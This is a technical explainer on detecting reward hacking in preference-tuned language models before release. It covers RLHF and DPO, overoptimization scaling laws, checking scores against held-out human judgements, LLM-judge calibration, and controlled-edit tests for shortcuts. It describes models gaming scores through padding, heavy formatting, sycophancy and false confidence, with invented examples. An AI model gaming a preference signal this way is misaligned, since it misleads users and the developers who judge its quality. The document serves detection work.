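# Detecting preference-signal gaming in fine-tuned language models before release

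## How preference tuning works and how a model can game it

Preference tuning is the stage in which developers train a language model towards answers that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and usually after instruction tuning, where it imitates examples of good answers. Developers can't have a person judge every answer the model produces during training, so they use an automated stand-in for human preference, such as a score from a second model. A *preference signal* is any score, ranking or rating used in this way.

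Preference-signal gaming, or gaming for short, means raising the preference signal without making the answers correspondingly better in people's informed judgement. For example, a model may earn higher scores by writing longer answers, breaking them into lists, agreeing with the user or dropping its hedges, while people who looked closely might find the answers no better than before. Gaming is one kind of what the wider literature calls reward hacking. Developers want to catch it before release, mostly by automated means, because reading answers by hand is slow and expensive.

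### From one comparison to a tuned model

The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), contrasts two answers, here called A and B, to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Answer A has a title, a stated goal, two lists under headings, a rule of thumb in bold and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Answer B is a single plain sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine and making the bedroom quiet and dark.

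Suppose a rater sees both answers and picks A. The click records that A won, but not why. Answer A looks more organised and also contains more advice (morning light, getting up when sleep won't come), and the rater may have preferred it for either reason. Raters also disagree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early OpenAI study that tuned models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers trained their raters carefully and monitored them throughout, but the raters matched the researchers' choices only 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time.

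The next step is to train a reward model, which turns thousands of such choices into a score for answers that no rater has seen. Developers usually build it from a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with a small added layer that outputs one number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

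Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is σ(1), or about 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no absolute meaning, and scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would yield the same prediction.

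This loss does not account for the rater's reasons. If raters tend to pick formatted answers, a reward model that adds half a point for headings may predict their choices better than one that doesn't, even if the raters picked those answers for the extra advice. Headings are then a *shortcut*, a feature that raises the score without making the response better.

In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well. The objective has two terms:

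maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected score of an answer y to a prompt x. The second is a penalty on the *KL distance*, a measure of how far the tuned model π has moved from its starting point π₀. To estimate this distance, one samples answers from the tuned model and averages log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which measures how much more probable each answer has become. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and to keep its outputs close to the kind that the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters because, in the set-up that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, raters compare answers from the model as it was before this step, so the reward model's training data include no human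 choices about text that only the tuned model would write.

*REBEL* (2024), a paper on an alternative tuning algorithm, used a penalty coefficient of 0.05 in its summarisation experiments. Suppose that tuning has made answer A about 160,000 times more probable, a log ratio of 12, and has left B unchanged. A's penalised score is then 1.5 − 0.05 × 12 = 0.9, still well above B's 0.5. Over an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), this increase amounts to making each token about 6% more probable. The penalty would cancel A's lead only at a log ratio of 20. It depends only on how much the probabilities change, so correcting a factual error and adding a decorative heading receive the same penalty if they change the probabilities equally.

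### Three variations

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Turned round, this means that the score of an answer equals β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that constant, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the language model directly:

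loss = −log σ(β · log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

Each rater's choice now directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without a scoring step. Bias in the choices therefore passes through one fewer stage before reaching the model, and developers who want to inspect the scorer must reconstruct it from the log ratios.

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change. If the reward model adds half a point for headings, answers with headings will be selected more often than their content deserves, and more so as n grows. The KL distance between the selected answers and the model's usual output is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16, so best-of-n is an easy way to apply a known and modest amount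 of optimization pressure to a scorer. Some developers then fine-tune the model on the selected answers, a technique called rejection sampling, which trains the model itself to produce the kind of answers that score highly.

An LLM judge is a language model that replaces the reward model, the human rater or both. It receives grading instructions, the user's question and one or more answers, then returns a grade or picks the best answer. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, which instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. A judge may not follow such instructions, so developers need to measure whether it does. Lambert reports that LLM judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, but developers widely use them to produce preference data because human comparisons are so expensive.

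### When a raised score counts as gaming

The theory of reward hacking offers a stricter vocabulary. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true reward over a set of policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model it is the set of probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

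J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

At least one change within the set increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (true value 3).

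Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies fill any volume in the space of possible policies, however small, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. This remains true even if only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies must not all lie on one line, as they would if each were a blend of the same two behaviours.

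This applies to language models less directly than it might seem. Even a network with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can reach form an infinite set without volume, a case that Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise. A developer choosing among a dozen saved versions of a model does face a finite set, but the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, not that the developer's reward model is one. Skalse and colleagues add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice, but they still advise treating learned rewards as almost certainly hackable and validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

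Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this definition is too restrictive to describe the proxies people actually use. They argue that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that were never good stand-ins, since optimising the exact opposite of the true reward would produce bad results but would arguably not be hacking. It should also set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred, a question on which they found little earlier work. Their definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before RLHF, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition in one of its proofs and calls it less strict than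 Skalse's.

Laidlaw's definition counts a model as gaming only if its true reward falls below that of the starting model, which is too lenient for a release decision. Suppose that tuning raises the score by one point on every prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people will prefer the tuned model's answers 73% of the time. If careful raters who can check the facts prefer them only 50% of the time, the true reward has not fallen, so Laidlaw's definition does not count this as gaming, even though none of the gain in score reflects better answers. The definition used here counts any shortfall between the predicted and actual preference rates, including partial cases, where a model improves and games at once.

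Most cases are probably a mix of gaming and real improvement, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Stiennon and colleagues found that their tuned models wrote longer summaries. After they controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred their largest model's summaries to the human-written ones dropped by about five points, to roughly 65%. The model had plainly improved, but whether the other five points were gaming depends on whether the extra words told readers something useful, which can't be determined from a word count.

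Four forms come up most often. Invented examples show what each looks like:

- Padding: a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the answer reaches "nine minutes" after a paragraph on the history of breakfast and before a reminder that tastes differ.
- Heavy formatting: a user asks whether a Tuesday train ticket is valid on Wednesday, and the model delivers "no" under three headings and a summary table.
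- Sycophancy, or flattery and undue agreement: a user shares a café's business plan that leaves out the rent, and the model praises the thoroughness of the figures. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 over behaviour of this kind.
- False confidence: a user asks when a village bridge went up, and the model states "1874" flatly although its training data supports nothing firmer than "the late nineteenth century".

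False confidence is harder to spot than the others, because a reader can see padding on the page but has to know something about bridges to recognize that "1874" is a guess.

### What a developer can test, and what "automated" means

Before release, a developer can test the preference data, the *scorer* (the reward model or LLM judge whose score tuning raises) and the tuned model. In the sleep example, a test of the data might count how often raters chose the answer with more headings. A test of the scorer might strip the headings from answer A and measure how far its score falls. A test of the tuned model would naturally compare it with the model before tuning, to see whether it now uses headings where it used to write a sentence. Some pipelines lack one of the three. DPO has no separate scorer, best-of-n has no newly tuned weights, and a pipeline that relies on an off-the-shelf judge may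 have no human preference data of its own.

Faults in the data are the easiest to fix because no model has been trained on them yet, but the data is also the furthest removed from what users will see. Tests of the finished model examine behavior closer to what users will see, but any faults they find are harder to fix because the model has already been trained.

A *detector* is any automated procedure that labels a response, a saved version of a model, a scorer or a dataset as showing gaming or a shortcut. "Automated" means that a program applies the test to each case without a person reading it. People usually still supply the labels that train or validate the detector, choose the threshold for raising a flag, and often read a sample of flagged cases before anyone acts. In the length check by Stiennon and colleagues, for example, a program can count the words, but the preferences that they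 adjusted came from hired raters. One common comparison sets the score against fresh human judgements held out of training, to find the point at which more tuning raises the score but no longer pleases people.

### How to measure a detector

Take a detector that reads 1,000 responses, of which careful human review has found 100 to show gaming. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
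|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 80 of 120, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean cases that the detector flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

Most detectors produce a graded suspicion score, and lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random gaming case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. We can calculate it from the table by treating the flag as the score. Pairing each of the 100 gaming responses with each of the 900 clean ones gives 90,000 pairs. The detector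 flags only the gaming response in 68,800 pairs. It flags both or neither in 20,400, and each of these ties counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (68,800 + 10,200) / 90,000, or about 0.88.

AUROC does not depend on how common gaming is, but precision does. If the same detector is run on 1,000 responses of which only 10 show gaming, with recall and false-positive rate unchanged, it will flag 8 real cases and 44 clean ones. The AUROC is still 0.88, but precision drops to 15%, so about five in every six flags a reviewer checks will be false alarms.

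## Comparing the score with held-out human judgements

If gaming is a gap between the score and what people prefer, the most direct way to find it is to measure both during tuning. The developer saves copies of the model (*checkpoints*) at intervals, records the average score of each checkpoint's answers, and has people judge the same answers. If the score keeps rising while people judge the answers to be no better or worse than before, the increase no longer reflects better answers.

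Developers can use this test without knowing how a model games the score. A length check will miss flattery and false confidence, but comparing the score with raters' choices can expose either fault, unless the fault also misleads the raters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to evaluate the final system with held-out human judgements rather than rely on a high reward-model score alone. Developers must keep these judgements out of the training of both the reward model and the tuned model, because a reward model will agree more often with the comparisons it was trained on than with new ones.

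### From human raters to a gold reward model

The summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues is the classic demonstration with real people. They trained models against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to produce lighter and heavier optimisation. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers preferred the models' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the predicted and actual preferences became anti-correlated.

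The study also shows why old labels can't replace new ones. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. It agreed with the labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the model tuned on human feedback. The learned reward models agreed with the labellers on 62% of comparisons between tuned models' summaries. A developer who had checked ROUGE only on the supervised models' summaries would have missed its drop in agreement.

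Tracing the whole rise and fall in this way takes many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always picking the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured the gold score at every stage, at almost no cost.

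The gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. Two simple curves fitted the gold score, measured from the starting model's average:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how quickly the returns diminish. Both depend on the proxy, and b shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. The curve also fit the results at the larger values, which they had not seen when they chose it. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, and they warn that it probably fails near the origin.

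With a = 1 and b = 0.2 under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to a KL distance of 6.25, or roughly 1,400 samples per prompt. With 16 samples, d is about 1.35 and the gold score is already 0.99, nearly four-fifths of the maximum. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion samples, so on these figures a developer using best-of-n would waste a lot of computing long before doing serious harm.

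Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the peak is at about 4.5 and the return to zero at about 12.2. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is little help in setting a limit for the other. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

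The gold score falls behind the proxy score well before the gold score peaks. If the proxy score in the best-of-n example rises by 1 for each unit of d, it has reached 2.5 when the gold score peaks at 1.25. Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is that part of any proxy's score is noise, so picking high-scoring answers partly picks lucky noise. If the noise is independent of true quality, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 above average will on average be only 1 better. This effect slows improvement but can't cause a decline. They attribute the decline mostly to the second cause, which is that some answers are unlike any in the reward model's training data, and a rule such as "longer is better" may no longer hold for them. A developer who waits for human preference to fall will therefore miss the first effect, although both count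 as gaming on the definition used here.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also do not expect the curves to hold for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, on the Reddit summarisation data with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same comparisons but different losses. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method. As the models moved further from the starting point,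 their win rate against the dataset's own summaries rose and then fell. The runs with the weakest penalties did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape remains open. Within a given model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible link between the quality of a model's answers and either its training loss or how accurately its implicit reward ranked the comparison data. A developer tuning with DPO therefore can't find the turning point from these training statistics and has to evaluate the model's answers.

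*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the rise and fall in true reward as common to RLHF, DPO and selection at inference time. It doesn't always happen, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n, given some regularity conditions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. If people's preference has clearly risen and then clearly fallen as n grew, the theorem implies that increasing n further won't reverse the decline. That gives a sound stopping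 rule for best-of-n, but the proof doesn't cover how true reward changes during an actual reinforcement learning run.

Other recent work examines how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a supplementary experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a smaller dataset produced a less accurate proxy and an earlier decline. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. Their theory implies that the KL distance a developer allows should grow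 no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the headline fit suggests, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

Collecting fresh labels on the tuned model's own answers and retraining the reward model helps only up to a point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. The decline shrank with each round, but the gains tapered off after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Each round also produces a new reward model, which needs its own comparison with human judgements.

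Where tasks have a checkable answer, the same comparison takes much less work. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model during reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, 141 answers in a larger pool of 320 examples had gone from right to wrong, only 4 had gone from wrong to right, and the average answer was 86 words longer. The logged KL distance between steps 15 and 45 was below 0.01. This figure may not be comparable with Gao's, because training logs often average KL per token, but it is a reason not to treat a small logged KL as proof of safety.

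Almost all of this evidence uses models in place of human judges. Gao, Aouad and Wolf used gold models, and Rafailov used GPT-4. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4 to compare tuned models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. These studies show that optimising one model's score can lower another's. It is an assumption that the second model's scores reflect human judgements. The main direct support for it here is Stiennon's experiment, which tested one task with an early reward model.

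### Running the test

A developer who wants to apply the idea to a real tuning run could proceed as follows.

1. Draw a fixed set of prompts that resembles expected use, and keep it out of all training.
2. Save the starting model and a series of checkpoints.
3. For every prompt, pair the checkpoint's answer with the starting model's. Shuffle the order and hide which model wrote which, then ask raters to pick the better answer.
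4. Run the scorer on the same pairs. For a reward model, apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each score difference and average the results, which gives a predicted win rate. For an LLM judge, use the judge's own win rate.
5. Compare the predicted win rate with the raters', and compute the correlation between scores and human judgements within each checkpoint.
6. Before looking at any results, write down what size of gap or drop will raise an alarm.

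The fourth step assumes that the reward model's scores are on the right scale. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies using a validation set, because the proxies were trained on labels that recorded only which answer was preferred, not by how much.

Invented results show how the choice of alarm matters:

| Checkpoint | Win rate predicted from the score | Win rate according to raters |
|---|---|---|
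| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 68% | 61% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | 81% | 55% |

Suppose each human win rate has a margin of error of 2.5 points, and the rule is to flag any checkpoint whose predicted win rate is more than 3 points above the top of that margin. Checkpoint 1 passes, but checkpoint 2 is flagged because its predicted rate of 68% is 4.5 points above the top of its margin, 63.5%, even though raters still like it better than checkpoint 1. A rule that waited for a clear fall in the human win rate would not flag anything until checkpoint 4. The developer may still release checkpoint 2, which has the highest human win rate of the four, but will know that the score has begun to overstate the model's progress.

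The correlation in step 5 catches a different fault, in which the scorer gets the average right but can no longer tell the tuned model's good answers from its bad ones. The correlation doesn't change if tuning adds headings to every answer and the scorer gives each a one-point bonus, because the scores within that checkpoint still rank the answers correctly. Only the win rate against the starting model reveals that problem. The correlation can also drop when the scorer hasn't changed, because tuning may make the answers more alike in quality and therefore harder to rank.

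In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) used a stress test based on controlled edits alongside an alarm for falling correlation between judge scores and human judgements. They tuned models with DPO against fixed LLM judges and sampled answers at ten checkpoints. Between the first and tenth checkpoints, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 for GPT-4 and from 0.79 to 0.58 for a Llama-3-70B judge. The alarm was set to fire when the drop exceeded the average drop in a calibration phase by two standard deviations. It fired at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama. Across their experiments, the warning came a median of three checkpoints before the human win rate fell below 50%.

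The full method reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.734, against 0.694 for correlation tracking without the stress test. These results are encouraging but rest on little human data. Akter and colleagues report 1,200 annotated pairs for 32 experimental conditions with ten checkpoints each. Spread evenly, that's fewer than four pairs per checkpoint in each condition, far too few to estimate a correlation. With 100 rated answers per checkpoint, the 95% intervals would be about 0.77 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.84 and 0.47 to 0.72 for the correlation of 0.61, so they wouldn't overlap.

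### How many judgements it takes

Win rates are more expensive to pin down. Suppose the developer wants to tell a checkpoint with a true win rate of 55% from one with 50%, both against the same reference answers. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting the difference when it exists. The number of comparisons for each checkpoint is

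n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50] / 0.05²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The result is about 1,560. Ten checkpoints need 15,600 comparisons, which at two minutes each come to 520 hours of rating. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would quadruple the number.

A developer needs fewer human judgements if raters compare a checkpoint's answers directly with those of the model it must beat. The developer then tests one win rate against a fixed 50%, and about 780 comparisons are enough. Using the same prompts throughout also helps, because an unusually easy or hard prompt then affects every checkpoint in a similar way.

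Repeated testing requires more comparisons. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tightening each to 0.5% keeps the overall chance at about 5%, but raises the number of comparisons each test needs from 1,560 to about 2,650. Picking the best checkpoint by human win rate also requires more comparisons. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each has 1,560 comparisons, the one with the highest win rate will look about two points better than it is, so the developer should confirm the result on fresh prompts.

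### Stretching human labels with an LLM judge

An LLM judge can label 10,000 pairs for far less than people can, but its verdicts may be systematically off. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine ones:

estimate = judge's win rate on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the small set

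Each label is 1 if the tuned model's answer wins and 0 if it loses. Suppose the judge gives the tuned model a win rate of 62% on 10,000 pairs. On another 300 pairs, which both the judge and human raters labelled, the judge's win rate is 7 points higher than the raters'. The corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

Its uncertainty has two parts, one from each set:

variance = Var(judge) / 10,000 + Var(human − judge) / 300

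The first part is tiny. For the second, suppose the judge and the raters disagree on 20% of pairs. The difference is then +1 or −1 on those pairs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.07² ≈ 0.195. The 95% interval is about ±5.1 points, compared with ±5.6 from the 300 human labels alone.

The 10,000 judge labels help only about as much as 70 extra human labels would. The judge removes uncertainty only to the extent that it predicts the individual human choices. The variance of the human labels is 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.248. Subtracting the judge's verdicts reduces it by only about a fifth, and the width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the variance. Having the judge label a million pairs instead of 10,000 would barely help, since almost all the remaining error comes from the 300 human-labelled pairs. PPI++, a refinement from 2024, gives the judge's labels a weight below one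 when they are unreliable. With the best weight, about 0.6 in this example, the interval narrows to ±4.6.

A better judge would help more, since 5% disagreement with no overall bias would give an interval of about ±2.7. But no judge can be that accurate on many preference tasks, because people disagree with one another. If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, as the researchers did in Stiennon et al., even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match a single rater at most about 84% of the time. On a task like that, 20% disagreement is close to the best a developer can get, unless several raters label each pair and the developer compares the judge with their majority.

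Recent work on calibrating judges mostly refines this idea. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the judge's average through two error rates. Applied to win rates, its *sensitivity* q₁ is the share of true wins that the judge calls wins, and its *specificity* q₀ the share of true losses that it calls losses. The correction is

true rate = (judge's rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

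With the paper's illustrative error rates, a judge misses 10% of wins and mistakes 30% of losses for wins. If the true win rate is 55%, the judge will report 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 63%, and the formula recovers (0.63 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 55%. The judge's bias changes with the true win rate. It is 8 points at 55%, but 10 points at 50% and zero at 75%, so a developer can't correct the result for the next checkpoint by subtracting the 8 points measured at this one.

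The two error rates are estimated from a limited number of human labels, and the interval has to account for that uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that naive intervals, which ignore the judge's errors, are too narrow and contain the true value less often than they should. It tested corrected estimates with two judges on three pairs of models whose true win rates were 45.1%, 49.6% and 52.3%, similar to the close comparisons used to choose between checkpoints. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool for calibrated analysis of small evaluation sets.

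*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) works on single scores instead of averages. It uses conformal prediction, which estimates from labelled examples how far the judge's scores tend to be from human ratings, to give each new score a range meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time. A person should read the answers with wide ranges, so the ranges help a developer decide where to spend a limited budget for human ratings.

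None of these methods makes it safe to calibrate a judge once and reuse the result for the whole tuning run. A calibration carries over to a new checkpoint only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and gaming can change them. Suppose the judge in the example initially mistakes 30% of losses for wins, and the model then learns a style during tuning that raises this to 45%. With the true win rate still at 55%, the judge now gives a win rate of about 70%. Correcting this with the old calibration gives 66%, so the developer sees an 11-point improvement that didn't happen. Only new human labels on the new checkpoint's answers would expose the error, so the developer would have to collect the 300 labels from the earlier example again for each checkpoint.

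## Testing with controlled edits whether a score rests on known shortcuts

When a checkpoint's predicted win rate exceeds its human win rate, the developer knows that the score overstates progress but not why. The model may be padding its answers, adding headings, flattering the user or dropping its hedges, and each needs a different fix. A developer can test for each by changing only that feature in an answer and scoring it again. If adding three headings raises the score by half a point, but people find the answer no better, then headings are a shortcut for that scorer.

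The test covers only features that somebody has thought of editing, so other researchers have built programs that search for unnamed ones. It needs few human labels because the scorer can rate both versions of every answer, and people have to judge only whether the change in score was deserved. Suppose the effect of an edit varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of one point. To detect an average effect of 0.2 points, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before, the developer needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.2², or about 200 pairs. An effect of that size would move a predicted win rate from 50% to 55%, a shift that took about 780 comparisons to detect with human raters.

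### Why correlation can mislead

Before editing anything, a developer can check whether high-scoring answers tend to be long. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Long Way to Go* for reward models trained on three preference datasets: WebGPT, with long, human-labeled answers to general questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with dialogue and machine-generated preferences. They then tuned 7-billion-parameter models against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

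| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after tuning (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal tuning | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, tuning on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

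For the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after tuning within each bucket. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within buckets. The tuned WebGPT and Stack models wrote much longer answers, so few had a counterpart of similar length from before tuning. They therefore repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer. The shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%.

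The last row comes from replacing the reward model with a formula that scores an answer by how close it is to a target length. The formula ignores quality, but tuning on it produced nearly the same win rates. Singhal and colleagues measured win rates with a panel of simulated annotators built on language models, and they warn that the panel may itself favour length. However, length alone did not determine the win rates. When they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rates were only 48%, 57% and 52%, although on WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than those from the length-tuned models.

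These figures are good grounds for suspecting that the reward models rewarded length itself, but they don't establish it. Suppose four answers to the sleep question contain one, two, three and four sound tips, each 20 words long. A scorer that gives a point for every tip and a scorer that gives a point for every 20 words will both rate them 1, 2, 3 and 4, in perfect correlation with length. Because the scores are identical, no statistic computed on these four answers can separate the two scorers, even after sorting by length. Adding 40 words of padding to each answer does separate them, because the word counter's scores rise by 2 while the tip counter's stay the same.

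Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. The model may have learned little except length, or length may have carried real information about quality, and the correlation is compatible with either explanation.

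The correlation between answer length and score can even have the opposite sign to a reward model's actual bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Scores from one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, rose with answer length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Yet they count it among the newer models that penalise verbosity, because in a controlled test these models were less likely to pick a correct answer after it was made wordier. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have tried to lower the scores of long answers and made the bias worse.

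### How to build a controlled pair

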